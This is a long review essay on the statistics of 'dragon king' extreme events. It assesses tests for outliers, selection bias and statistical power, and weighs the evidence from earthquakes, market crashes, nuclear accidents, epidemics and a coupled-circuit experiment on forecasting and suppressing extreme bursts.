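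The two-regime interpretation also makes the concept of a dragon king too broad. The largest 10% of the Nasdaq drawdowns are about 154 events in 29 years, or about five a year. It would be odd to call events this common dragon kings, and a mechanism that produces them this often is part of how the market normally works. Johansen and Sornette's original claim was about a few exceptional crashes. Janczura and Weron's restricted fit tests that claim by leaving the top 1% of drawdowns out of the fit and then comparing them with the next 9%. For the Nasdaq, the test did not support the claim. *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* later avoided part of the problem by using a power law as the null model.

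Janczura and Weron's restricted fit does find outliers in electricity prices. They examined daily price changes in Germany and New South Wales from 2007 to 2009, separately for each hour of the day. Some changes were well above the fitted power law in nearly all daytime hours in New South Wales, but only in some night hours in Germany. The way some buyers bid is a plausible amplifier. Electricity is hard to store, and these buyers routinely bid the maximum price allowed to secure their supply. This usually costs them little because everyone pays the same market price, but when supply is short, their bids can push that price up enormously. The case for dragon kings is therefore stronger here than for the Nasdaq, although Janczura and Weron did not check whether such bids set the price on the days with outliers.

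### False alarms in artificial data

Riva, Neuman and Guadagnini (2013), in *On the identification of Dragon Kings among extreme-valued outliers*, applied Janczura and Weron's test, the U-test and the DK-test to 12 artificial signals. Each signal came from a single distribution with power-law tails and had about 25,000 values in each tail. The signals contained no dragon kings, but all three tests gave false positives. Riva and colleagues concluded that the tests are not robust enough to diagnose dragon kings reliably.

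However, any test at the 10% level should raise a false alarm in about 10% of cases. The 12 signals have 24 tails, so about 2.4 false alarms should occur by chance. Riva and colleagues used the DK-test only on the five tails where Janczura and Weron's test had flagged the largest event, and the DK-test also flagged it in three of them. Three is close to the number expected by chance, so the experiment is weak evidence against the DK-test.

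The five false alarms from Janczura and Weron's test are more concerning. The test's interval relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when the expected number of events is far below one. In Riva and colleagues' version, the largest event lies above the 90% interval whenever the fitted law predicts fewer than about 0.22 events of at least that size. Under a pure power law, this happens in 20% of samples, so about 4.8 false alarms would be expected in 24 tails. The U-test avoids this error because it uses the exact binomial probability.

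The interval also applies to one size at a time, as Janczura and Weron point out. An interval that contains the whole curve 95% of the time has to be wider. An analyst who scans the tail for any point outside the narrower interval will often find one, and Riva and colleagues found at least one in every signal.

### Selection of events and tests

A p-value is valid if the analyst would have tested the event whatever its size, but researchers usually test an event because it looked unusually large. If someone inspects ten independent records that follow a power law with α = 1, there is a 65% chance that in at least one of them the largest event is at least ten times the size of the second largest. Tested alone, that record has a p-value of 0.10 or less, and a reader who doesn't know about the other nine will find it more convincing than it is.

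*Evaluation of the statistical evidence for Characteristic Earthquakes in the frequency-magnitude distributions* (Naylor, Main and colleagues, 2009) describes a sample bias in earthquake research, where a region attracts attention because it has just had a large earthquake. Main and Naylor argue that statistical tests should account for the search that led to the sample. Sornette and Ouillon respond that the U-test and the DK-test address the problem. These tests correct for the wide gaps that power laws produce, but not for the number of other regions or periods the analyst could have chosen.

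Trying several thresholds has a similar effect. If the tests at ten thresholds were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.10 would again be 65%. The real chance is lower because the samples overlap, but it is still well above 10%. The smallest p-value is also an unreliable guide to the number of outliers. In Wheatley and Sornette's simulations, the tests often continued to reject the null model after the block of suspected outliers had grown to include ordinary events.

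The best way to avoid selection bias is to choose the record, threshold and test before seeing the largest event. When that is impossible, the researcher can simulate the entire search. Each simulation should include as many records as the researcher examined and use the same rule to select the most extreme result. The p-value is the share of simulations whose selected result is at least as extreme as the real one.

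### Colorado River floods

Combining records of different lengths can make an event look like a dragon king, even if nobody is searching for one. *Black swans, power laws, and dragon-kings* (Sachs et al., 2012) contains an example, which Sornette and Ouillon examine in detail.

The data are the largest flood of each year on the Colorado River at Lees Ferry, Arizona, from 1921 to 1962. The log-Pearson type 3 distribution, the standard choice for flood forecasts in the United States, fits these 42 floods reasonably well except for the largest. Sachs and colleagues added two older floods, one in 1884 with an estimated flow of 8,800 cubic metres per second and one between 1,200 and 1,600 years ago with an estimated flow of 14,000 cubic metres per second. They assigned these floods return periods of 112 and 1,400 years.

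Sachs and colleagues argued that a power law could describe the three largest floods, so dragon kings were not needed to explain them. Sornette and Ouillon saw signs of two populations in the same plot, because the power law did not fit the smaller floods. But they pointed out that the two older floods don't belong in a 42-year record. The typical largest event grows with the length of the record as n^(1/α), so the largest flood in more than a thousand years should be much larger than the largest in 42.

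Adding the largest flood from a long period to a shorter record can make a flood that is ordinary for the long period look like a significant outlier. The typical largest flood in N years is (N/n)^(1/α) times the typical largest in n years. If an analyst adds the N-year flood to the n-year record, the gap formula puts the probability of a gap this large at n/N, whatever the value of α. For a typical 1,400-year flood in a 42-year record, that is 42/1,400, or 3%.

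To avoid this, the analyst can use only the 42 years of measurements, or use the longer period but include only floods large enough that the older record would have captured them all. Sornette and Ouillon suggest that the largest flood in the 42-year record might still be a dragon king, but that only a test designed for a single event could show it. They consider the question open for floods in general.

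### Real dragon kings that the tests miss

The opposite error is just as important, because a negative result is easy to mistake for proof that a system has no dragon kings. Suppose that a power law governs a system, and an amplifier makes the event that would have been the largest A times larger still. If α is known, a test of the gap at significance level p will detect the amplification with probability

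p × A^α,

or with certainty once this reaches 1. At the 5% level, a tenfold amplification is certain to be detected when α = 2, but has only a 50% chance of detection when α = 1 and an 18% chance when α = 0.55. Detection is therefore hardest in heavy-tailed systems, where the largest events account for most of the harm.

The formula does not depend on the length of the record either, so more events give a better estimate of α but do not make a gap of a given size more significant. Tests that use the sizes of several suspects can do better when there is more than one dragon king, but only if they suit the pattern of outliers. Wheatley and Sornette added a cluster of three outliers, each about 55 times the threshold, to samples of 12 ordinary events. A block test rejected the null model in only 13% of these samples, even when given the correct number of outliers, while the mixture-model test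 rejected it in 93%.

A wrong null model can also hide dragon kings. If the tail of ordinary events is lighter than the model assumes, tests that add up event sizes lose power. Wheatley and Sornette found that, in samples of 30 with three real outliers, a preliminary test had a 60% to 80% chance of failing to detect this error in the model.

Pisarenko and Sornette suggest combining dragon kings from different records. If ten comparable records each contained one event amplified tenfold, a test of their combined gaps would almost certainly detect the pattern, even with α = 0.55. But the records must be chosen without regard to their largest events, or the selection problem returns on a larger scale.

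Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose one in ten of the events that researchers test is a real dragon king. At the 5% significance level, if a test detects half of the real dragon kings, about 53% of its positive results would be correct. If it detects only 18%, about 29% would be correct. One in ten is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that an event is 95% likely to be a dragon king.

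### What a sound claim requires

A convincing claim that an event is a dragon king starts with a researcher choosing the threshold, the measure of size and the number of suspected outliers in advance. One way to do this is to fit the null model to an earlier period or a comparable system and then test later events. The event that first suggested the idea can motivate such a test but cannot also confirm the claim.

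The event should stand out under several plausible null models. A very large event is often less likely under a lognormal or stretched exponential than under a power law, so rejecting only the lighter-tailed models is weak evidence for a dragon king. The result also depends on the estimate of α. A twentyfold gap has a 5% probability if α = 1 but a 9% probability if α = 0.8, and an estimate from 25 events could easily be off by that much. The DK-test allows for this sampling error, but not for a tail that becomes heavier at sizes beyond the fitted events.

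Finally, there must be evidence, independent of the event's size, that an amplifier was at work. For example, Tidwell and Wilson measured how easily air passes through a block of sandstone at hundreds of points, and Riva and colleagues analyzed the differences between those points. At the 10% level, Janczura and Weron's test flagged 13 of the 1,344 differences as negative dragon kings, and the other two tests gave largely similar results. But the block showed no visible sign of an unusual structure, and Riva and colleagues concluded that the result was an artefact of sampling. By contrast, meteorologists can recognize a hurricane's mechanism without knowing how much rain it produces. Researchers should also look for the proposed mechanism in ordinary events, because if it is just as strong in them, it cannot explain why one event became so much larger.

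## Evidence from earthquakes, markets, nuclear accidents and epidemics

Few claims about real disasters come close to meeting these requirements. Researchers have looked for dragon kings among earthquakes, market falls, nuclear accidents and epidemics, but they have mostly chosen candidate events after learning their size. The evidence is much better in some of these fields than in others.

### Characteristic earthquakes

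The idea that the largest earthquakes form a separate group predates the term "dragon king". In 1984 the geologists David Schwartz and Kevin Coppersmith proposed that a fault or fault segment repeatedly produces large earthquakes of nearly the same size. Small and moderate earthquakes on the fault would follow the Gutenberg-Richter law, while these "characteristic" earthquakes would be more frequent than its extrapolation predicts. In some versions of the hypothesis, they also recur at fairly regular intervals.

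Forecasts based on this idea failed. Sornette and Ouillon recount that Kagan and Jackson checked a 1979 assessment of seismic zones against later earthquakes and found that large earthquakes were more frequent in the zones with low ratings. Stuart Nishenko refined the model and published forecasts for zones around the Pacific, but Kagan and Jackson reported in 1995 that the earthquakes since 1989 did not support them. Rong and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2003. These failures are strong evidence against regular recurrence on fixed segments, but weaker evidence against dragon kings, which need not recur at all.

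The best-known example was a stretch of the San Andreas fault at Parkfield, California. Six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck it since the 1850s, and seismologists used the dates to forecast the next one. It came on 28 September 2004, more than ten years after the forecast's 95% interval ended.

The size of the Parkfield earthquake is weak evidence too. Sachs and colleagues examined earthquakes from 1972 to 2009 in the zone of its aftershocks. Extrapolating from the smaller ones gave a largest magnitude of 5.65. The actual largest was 5.95, which corresponds to about 2.8 times as much energy. But the number of earthquakes typically falls tenfold for each unit of magnitude, so if one earthquake is expected above 5.65, an average of 0.5 is expected above 5.95, which gives about a 40% chance of at least one. Kagan, Jackson and Geller's *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011,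 R.I.P* (2012) likewise reports that the observations fall within the Gutenberg-Richter range and lack the surplus of magnitude-6 events that the characteristic model implies.

Using the aftershock zone can also make an ordinary earthquake look almost statistically significant, because the earthquake is compared with its own aftershocks. According to Båth's law, the largest aftershock is typically about 1.2 magnitude units smaller than the main earthquake. Helmstetter and Sornette showed in 2003 that this gap requires no special mechanism, since it follows from the power law for earthquake energies combined with the rule for how many aftershocks an earthquake of a given size triggers. But an analyst who treats the main earthquake and its aftershocks as independent draws from one power law would give a gap this large a probability of only 6%.

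Other studies have not settled whether some earthquakes are dragon kings. Field and Page found in 2011 that data for the southern San Andreas fault fit a Gutenberg-Richter law without characteristic earthquakes, although they wanted more work on how robust this finding was. Amitrano found that Californian earthquakes above magnitude 6 from 1990 to 2010 departed significantly from the power law. In 2012 Sornette and Ouillon concluded that there was "no irrefutable evidence" for dragon kings among earthquakes.

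### Haicheng and Tangshan

In *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, Li, Sornette and colleagues argue that a dragon-king earthquake can break through several fault segments, whereas the characteristic model assigns each segment its own earthquake. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake ruptured at least three segments. Segment-based hazard calculations had treated an earthquake of that size as essentially impossible. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) also calls the characteristic model an oversimplification and describes dragon kings as an alternative to both that model and a strict Gutenberg-Richter law.

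In computer simulations of faults, some ruptures stop by themselves, at magnitudes up to about 6 or 6.5. Others release elastic energy that drives them onward until they meet a strong barrier, and this feedback is the proposed amplifier. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* identifies these runaway ruptures with dragon kings, but says that nobody yet knows whether the two groups can be told apart in earthquake records.

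Li and Sornette cite a 2004 study by Pisarenko and Sornette as evidence for dragon kings. The study found a change in the distribution for subduction zones at about magnitude 8.1. But *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* lists it among studies in which the largest earthquakes are rarer than the Gutenberg-Richter law predicts, and says that this kind of departure does not produce dragon kings.

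Whether an earthquake stands out can also depend on the area and period chosen. The review plots earthquakes around the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 in 15 windows, with radii from 100 to 2,000 km and lengths from 10 to 30 years. By eye, Wenchuan stands out in all except the largest and longest.

To make the choice of area less arbitrary, Li and Sornette defined it from the data. They spread each earthquake into a smooth hill on a map, with larger earthquakes making higher hills, and added the hills together. They treated each area above a chosen height as a cluster and kept the clusters that changed little when they varied the height. They applied this method to Chinese records around Bohai Bay and used the inward max-robust-sum test on the Haicheng earthquake of February 1975 and the Tangshan earthquake of July 1976, the latter of which killed nearly 240,000 people by official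 count.

The table gives the range of p-values across three cluster heights. Local magnitude is calculated from the shaking that seismographs record, and moment magnitude from the fault's area, slip and rigidity.

| Earthquake and magnitude | Compared with earlier events | Compared with later events | Compared with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haicheng, local 7.4 | 0.006–0.010 | 0.056–0.076 | 0.047–0.060 |
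| Haicheng, moment 7.0 | 0.009–0.014 | 0.110–0.154 | 0.119–0.155 |
| Tangshan, local 7.9 | 0.039–0.053 | 0.019–0.031 | 0.023–0.034 |
| Tangshan, moment 7.5 | 0.113–0.141 | 0.064–0.095 | 0.070–0.105 |

With moment magnitudes, 15 of the 18 underlying p-values exceed 0.05. Li and Sornette prefer local magnitudes because most of the smaller earthquakes are recorded in them, and a test should use the same scale for all events. This is reasonable, but the result for Tangshan still depends on a difference of 0.4 units between two accepted measures of the same earthquake.

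Haicheng's p-values against earlier events remain low after the change of scale, but they come from very short records. In the smallest cluster the record starts in February 1973, two years before the earthquake, and in the others it starts in November 1970. Almost any large earthquake will stand out from the few years before it. Li and Sornette also drew the clusters from the whole record, including the two earthquakes under test and their aftershocks. At Tangshan, the earlier events include four earthquakes between 1562 and 1935, when the record was far from complete. Li and Sornette argue that these four hardly affect the result, but they advise caution about both sets of earlier events because both are small.

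Li and Sornette also examined four other earthquakes and found p-values of 0.05 or less for each. They skipped the clustering step, using aftershock zones or the surroundings of injection sites instead, and they present the results only as a reason for further tests. Caution is needed because a record chosen for containing a very large earthquake will make that earthquake look anomalous even if it fits the ordinary power law. For Tohoku, their record begins in 1997, and by Kagan and Jackson's extrapolation the chance of a magnitude-9 earthquake there in the following 14 years was only 4 to 5%.

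Li and Sornette have a good reply to the older negative studies. Pooling many faults can hide an outlier on one of them, and a failure to reject the Gutenberg-Richter law may mean only that the test was weak. With α = 2/3, a gap test at the 5% level would detect a tenfold amplification of energy only 23% of the time. These problems make the question hard to settle, but they are not evidence that dragon-king earthquakes exist.

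Some other natural hazards show no sign of dragon kings. Sachs and colleagues report that power laws fit the sizes of landslides and wildfires well, even for the largest events. Volcanic eruptions, including Toba, also follow a power law. Forest-fire models, unlike the wildfire data, do produce an excess of very large fires.

### Market drawdowns

Financial markets provide far more data than faults do. *Critical Market Crashes* summarizes Johansen and Sornette's results for stock indices, currencies, gold and individual companies. An exponential or stretched exponential curve fits about 98% of drawdowns, but the largest are up to three times as large as the curve predicts. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* gives the share as 99% and reports that extreme drawdowns are 10 to 100 times as frequent as predicted. Both descriptions can be true because the curve falls steeply,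 so a modest excess in size corresponds to a large excess in frequency.

Outliers are widespread among drawdowns, the falls from peak to trough, but not universal. The French CAC 40 index showed no clear outliers, and only about half of the series had outliers among drawups, the rises from trough to peak. *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers* reports outliers among the drawdowns of 29 of the largest American companies and confirms the result with artificial price series. These findings assume that the chosen curve is the right null model, and Janczura and Weron's analysis of the Nasdaq gives good reason to doubt that.

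Filimonov and Sornette used a power law in *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns*. The paper covers futures contracts whose prices follow a stock index, at 30-second intervals. The corrected reanalysis by Wheatley and Sornette covers 11 American and European contracts from January 2005 to December 2011.

Wheatley and Sornette measured drawdowns within each trading day. A drawdown ended once the price rose from its low by more than the standard deviation of the previous day's 30-second returns. They divided each drawdown's size by that standard deviation to compare calm and turbulent periods. From the 500 largest drawdowns in each contract, they estimated a tail exponent α between 4.1 and 4.8. In a tail this light, the largest drawdown has only about a 5% chance of being at least twice the size of the second largest.

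Eight of the 11 contracts had outliers at the 10% level, when about one would be expected by chance. The exceptions were the Dutch and Swedish contracts and one on large companies across the euro area. The number of outliers was sometimes a matter of judgement. The S&P 500 contract had either seven or none, depending on whether one sees separate outliers or a tail that becomes heavier.

The eight results are not independent, because the largest drawdowns came from only two events. In the French, German, British, Swiss and Spanish contracts, the largest drawdown came on 7 July 2005, when bombs exploded on London's transport network. In the three American contracts, it came in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The scaling also makes a fall after a quiet day count as larger than the same fall after a turbulent one. None of the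 eight drawdowns came from the financial crisis of 2008.

The London bombings were an external shock, so this outlier is a dragon king only if traders' reactions to one another made the fall much larger than the news alone would have. The tests cannot separate the effect of the news from the effect of those reactions.

The Flash Crash is a better candidate. Wheatley and Sornette attribute it to instability within the market and cite Filimonov and Sornette, who found that up to 70 to 80% of trades are reactions to earlier ones over periods from fractions of a second to tens of minutes. In the branching model, this means an R of 0.7 to 0.8, so one outside impulse leads to three to five trades on average. Filimonov and Sornette also found that this feedback strengthens around crashes. If R briefly reaches 1, a cascade of selling can continue without further news. This evidence for an amplifier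 doesn't rely on the size of the fall alone, though it comes from the same group that proposed the hypothesis.

Filimonov and Sornette also found that the most extreme drawdowns happen quickly and consist mainly of a few very large price changes. This differs from Sornette's example of three daily falls of 10%. An outlier made of a few huge changes could come from feedback or a single piece of news, so each case has to be investigated separately.

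Studies disagree on whether the crash of 19 October 1987 was an outlier. An earlier analysis of daily changes in the Dow Jones from 1977 to 2005 filtered out the usual clustering of turbulent days, tested the two largest falls and found no outliers. Wheatley and Sornette object that the analysis estimated α from 732 falls, including many below the straight part of the tail, and that the second-largest fall masked the largest. When they tested the six largest falls together against at most 200, they obtained p-values below 0.05.

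Both objections are sound, but Wheatley and Sornette settled on six after looking at the plot, so their p-values are too low. The six also have no common cause. They include the end of a long boom in 1987, a fall in the junk bond market in 1989 and the reopening of the exchange after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wheatley and Sornette could not explain a fall in 1991 or another that they date to 9 November 1986. That day was a Sunday, so they probably mean 11 September 1986, when the Dow fell by more than 4%.

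### Nuclear accidents

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014 that caused at least one death or $50,000 in damage. The data come from news reports, official filings and academic papers in English. The cost figures include clean-up, evacuation, lost production and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. The 2011 Fukushima disaster cost $166 billion, nearly 60% of the total for all 174 accidents.

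That share is consistent with a power law, so it does not make Fukushima a dragon king. For accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, Wheatley and colleagues estimate an α of about 0.55. With a tail this heavy, the largest event usually accounts for a large part of the total. Fukushima cost about five times as much as Chernobyl, the next most expensive accident. A power law with α = 0.55 produces a ratio at least that large 40% of the time.

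The amounts of radiation released provide better evidence. Wheatley and colleagues use the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, on which each unit is a tenfold increase in radiation. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 Kyshtym disaster in the Soviet Union score between 7.3 and 8.0. The next highest score is 5.2, so the smallest of these four accidents released more than 100 times as much radiation as the fifth-largest. A power law describes the smaller releases reasonably well. Wheatley and colleagues give its exponent as 0.72 and call it similar to the exponent for costs, but they measure the two on different logarithmic scales. For the amount of radiation itself, 0.72 corresponds to an α of only about 0.31.

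Because the four releases form a cluster, Wheatley and colleagues fitted the mixture model to the 15 scores above 3.5. Its bell curve is centred at 7.68. Each of the four accidents has at least a 94% probability of belonging to it, while the fifth has a probability close to zero. The p-value for the mixture is 0.04 in this paper and 0.01 in Wheatley and Sornette's. The two papers report identical estimates, so they must have converted the same result into a p-value differently. The 0.04 matches the usual large-sample formula, which is unreliable for mixtures. The mixture test also gives too many false positives in samples this small.

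Wheatley and Sornette ran other tests on the radiation scores and the costs. The suspected outliers in cost are Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan. The entries are p-values, except those for the outward test.

| Test | Radiation, top 20 | Radiation, top 15 | Cost, top 20 | Cost, top 18 | Cost, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
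| DK-test | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sum-robust-sum | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.04 |
| Max-robust-sum, inward | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Outward | no outliers | 4 outliers | no outliers | 3 outliers | 3 outliers |

Wheatley and Sornette expected most of these tests to miss a cluster, and their simulations support this. But they chose the mixture model after seeing that the releases formed a cluster. By a simple calculation, the p-value would be about 0.003 if someone had decided in advance to test the gap below the fourth-largest release. It is about 0.05 if the widest gap, weighted by rank, could have appeared anywhere among the 15 scores, so the cluster is only suggestive.

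The proposed amplifier is that, beyond a certain point, one failure leads to the next and the accident becomes uncontrollable. This is plausible for a reactor whose core is melting, but it fits Kyshtym less well, which was an explosion in a tank of radioactive waste. A very large release also does not always mean a very large cost. Fukushima cost sixty times as much as Three Mile Island despite releasing less radiation. The database has no radiation figure for Tsuruga.

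Even weak evidence for dragon kings can greatly change an estimate of risk. Wheatley and colleagues calculated the annual cost that accidents at the world's 388 reactors would together exceed in only one year in 100. They did this with a single power law, and again with a heavier tail above $1.1 billion to represent dragon kings.

| Accidents per reactor per year | Single power law | With dragon kings |
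|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $54 billion | $121 billion |
| 0.0025 | $82 billion | $221 billion |
| 0.003 | $116 billion | $332 billion |

The full range from $54 billion to $332 billion overstates the effect of dragon kings because it also includes a 50% increase in the accident rate. At a fixed rate, the heavier tail multiplies the loss by 2.2 to 2.9. Wheatley and colleagues estimated this tail's α of 0.4 from the five most expensive accidents, with a standard error of 0.19. The estimate is less than one standard error from 0.55, so the data barely distinguish the two columns.

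Wheatley and colleagues' best-known forecast is a 50% chance of another nuclear accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. It assumes the highest accident rate and the heavier tail. With the lowest rate and a single power law, the period for the same 50% chance lengthens to about 130 years. They describe the uncertainty as tremendous.

Some nuclear experts object to statistical forecasts of accidents because no two reactors are alike and the industry changes its designs after each major accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty and still find stable patterns. But the pattern in their own data changed after about 1980, when the median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million and the tail became heavier. They suggest that better safety measures may have suppressed moderate accidents while increasing the risk from rare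 extreme ones. They also note that operators may have begun to report more small accidents, which would lower the median without making anything safer. These figures come from the April 2015 preprint, and a journal version followed in 2017.

### Epidemics

For epidemics, the main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. Wheatley and Sornette used an international disaster database with 1,368 outbreaks between 1900 and 2015. Because the database leaves out pandemics or counts only their deaths in particular countries, they added the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009.

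The early record contains the great outbreaks of plague, cholera and influenza but few of the smaller ones, which would distort a tail fitted to the whole century. Wheatley and Sornette therefore fitted the tail to outbreaks since 1960. The 168 with more than 300 deaths gave an α of 1.05, with a standard error of 0.08. They then asked whether the 14 outbreaks since 1900 with more than 10,000 deaths would be outliers if they happened now. They say that only one of the 14 occurred after 1960, although they added pandemics for both 1968 and 2009.

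Researchers testing whether 14 large disease outbreaks were outliers began with the smallest, a cholera outbreak that killed 10,276 people in Egypt in 1947. They compared it with the modern outbreaks that had killed between 300 and 10,000 people, and report a p-value of 0.002 from the DK-test. Since the other 13 were larger, they concluded that all 14 were outliers.

This p-value cannot be right. With an α of about 1.05, it would require the Egyptian outbreak to be about 370 times as deadly as the next largest, which would then have killed only 28 people. Every outbreak in the sample killed at least 300. Extending the fitted power law to some of the suspected outliers also shows that an outbreak of this size is not surprising.

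| Outbreak | Deaths | Expected number at least this large among 168 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera in Egypt, 1947 | 10,276 | 4.1 | 98% |
| Influenza, 2009 | 150,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Influenza, 1957 or 1968 | 1 million | 0.03 | 3% |
| Influenza, 1918 | 50 million | 0.0006 | 0.06% |

The power law predicts about four outbreaks as deadly as the Egyptian one in a sample of this size, so the Egyptian outbreak is not an outlier, and the conclusion about the other 13 does not follow from it. The 2009 pandemic is not an outlier either. The 1918 pandemic lies far above the modern tail, even after roughly doubling the expected number of outbreaks that deadly to cover the whole period since 1900.

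The war also plausibly amplified the 1918 influenza pandemic. Wheatley and Sornette describe how the disease spread through a crowded army camp in Kansas, crossed the Atlantic on troopships and reached the armies of both sides. Governments at war censored news of it and did little to slow it. But vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation have since changed how epidemics grow, so a gap between 1918 and the tail of modern epidemics may reflect medical progress as much as a special mechanism at the time.

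The source of the data creates a further bias. If a database leaves out pandemics, a tail fitted to it will be too light, and pandemics will look like outliers when added back. It would be fairer to identify pandemics by how they spread and then compare their death tolls with those of other outbreaks, as meteorologists do with hurricanes. That would require a consistent definition of an event. AIDS, for example, has killed about 36 million people by Wheatley and Sornette's count but is not in the database.

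### Ranking the evidence

The market evidence is the strongest of the four because there are thousands of drawdowns, their tail is light enough that a moderate excess is noticeable, and there is separate evidence of feedback between trades in the Flash Crash. But this evidence supports one or a few dragon kings, not the broader claim that the largest 1 or 2% of drawdowns form a distinct class.

The nuclear evidence ranks second because of the cluster of large radiation releases. A wide gap separates these from smaller releases, and a mechanism that amplifies accidents is plausible, but the result depends on 15 accidents and a test chosen to suit them. The evidence from accident costs is weaker.

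Earthquakes provide the third-strongest evidence for dragon kings. Li and Sornette's clustering method selects areas more systematically than earlier studies did, and runaway rupture is a well-specified mechanism. But their results depend on short records and on the choice of magnitude scale, and forecasts from the related characteristic earthquake model failed. A test on regions and periods chosen before a large earthquake could strengthen or weaken the evidence.

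The evidence from epidemics is the weakest. The 1918 pandemic may well have been a dragon king, but the published test does not show it, and the early records that could provide a fair comparison are missing.

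## Whether dragon kings give warning and can be prevented

The idea of dragon kings is useful in practice only if they give warning. Statistical tests can't show whether they do, because the tests identify a dragon king after it has happened. The evidence has to come from forecasts made in advance, or from a mechanism that changes something measurable beforehand. A few laboratory systems offer both, but the evidence from markets is much weaker.

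### Slower recovery near a transition

A phase transition is a change in a system's collective behaviour when a control variable crosses a critical value. The best-known warning signs appear as the variable approaches that value. The system then behaves like a ball in a bowl that is gradually becoming shallower. After a small push, the ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom, and random pushes carry it further from the centre. Once the bowl is flat, the ball can roll away.

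Sornette and Osorio give the equation for a simple system of this type:

r(t) = βr(t − 1) + ε(t).

Here r(t) is the distance from the normal state at time t, ε(t) is a random shock, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the distance that remains one step later. A shallower bowl means a β closer to 1. After k steps, β^k of a shock remains. The correlation between successive values is β. The variance of r is σ²/(1 − β²), where σ² is the variance of the shocks, because each step multiplies the existing variance by β² and adds σ².

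| β (also the correlation between successive values) | Steps until 90% of a shock has faded | Variance of r compared with that of the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 229 | 50 times |

Slower recovery, higher correlation and higher variance are therefore three effects of one change. *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system* (Cavalcante, Oriá and colleagues, 2013) cites laboratory populations of yeast as a case where these signs made a coming transition detectable. Sornette wrote in 2025 that the signs show that a change of regime is approaching, but not exactly when it will happen.

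### When the signals fail

A large enough external shock can push even a stable system into a transition, so the transition may come without any of these warning signs. Sornette suggested in 2026 that analysts should study how a system responded to earlier shocks, because a fragile system reacts strongly and recovers slowly. This method helps only if the system has already experienced shocks.

Fast transitions are also hard to detect in time, because estimating β takes many observations. With n observations, the standard error is about √((1 − β²)/n). Suppose β rises from 0.8 to 0.9. With 100 observations at each level, the difference of 0.1 is less than 1.5 times its standard error, too little to distinguish it from chance. With 1,000 at each level, it is more than four times its standard error. If a system passes through its transition within a few hundred observations, there may not be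 enough data to detect the change before the transition is over.

Variance can rise even when no transition is near, which causes false alarms. If the shocks double in size, for example, the variance of r quadruples even if β stays the same. The rarer transitions are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose one period in 50 comes just before a transition, and a signal appears in 90% of those periods and in 10% of the others. Only about 16% of the alarms would be correct.

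In the same 2025 essay, Sornette describes growing fluctuations as a universal warning sign, including for speculative bubbles, but also says that volatility was often stable or falling before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. If so, rising volatility is not a reliable warning of a crash. An analyst who accepts either rising or falling volatility as a warning will nearly always find one. Sornette's own forecasts rely mainly on accelerating price growth instead.

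### Two coupled circuits

In the clearest demonstration that dragon kings can be forecast and prevented, Cavalcante, Sornette and colleagues connected two nearly identical chaotic electronic circuits so that the first drove the second. Two voltages and a current describe each circuit's state. The connection continually corrects the second circuit's state towards the first's, so the two usually fluctuate together. Occasionally they diverge briefly, and the size of each such event is the largest difference between them before they return.

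The largest bursts begin when both circuits come close to an unstable state in which all voltages and currents are zero. Near this state, any small difference between the circuits grows exponentially. The circuits always differ slightly because of electrical noise and because their components match only to within about 1%. Their distance from the unstable state grows at the same rate as the difference between them, until they reach the edge of their normal range. The size of the burst therefore depends on the ratio of the initial difference to the initial distance. Halving the initial distance roughly doubles the burst, but only about half as many approaches come that close. This produces a power law with α = 1, as the experiment found for small and medium bursts.

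If the circuits get closer to the unstable state than they are to each other, they can leave it in opposite directions. The difference between them then grows to nearly the largest value the system allows. In a record of almost a million bursts, these events form a separate peak at sizes above 2.4, whereas the power law holds from 0.04 to 1.8.

Cavalcante and colleagues call the events in the peak dragon kings, but they also report that the peak contains about as much probability as the power law would have assigned to all larger sizes. Bursts this large are therefore about as frequent as the power law predicts, and they form a peak because the circuits' limited range confines them to a narrow band of sizes. They barely stand out when measured by exceedance probability, and in the group's derivation the same unstable state produces the power law. The forecasts worked because the group understood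 how large bursts start, which would have helped just as much without the peak.

To make the forecasts, the group measured the state of the first circuit continuously. A sustained drop below 0.5, on a scale that reaches about 4, meant that a large burst was likely. They chose this threshold by trial to minimize false predictions. There is little time to act because, close to the unstable state, a difference of 0.01 would grow to 2.4 in only about a quarter of a millisecond.

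Whenever the first circuit was below the threshold, an additional connection nudged the second circuit towards the first. The nudges were 3% of the size of the system and were active 1.5% of the time. The largest bursts disappeared, while small and medium ones continued as before. Small nudges were enough because they acted while the difference between the circuits was still tiny.

Few systems outside the laboratory offer the advantages of this experiment. Six variables described the two circuits completely, the equations were known, and earlier research had located the unstable state. The group could measure the circuits constantly and adjust the threshold using a very large number of past events. Even so, the numerical model matched the experiment only with a threshold of 0.32 instead of 0.5, and the size of the largest remaining bursts depended heavily on the threshold.

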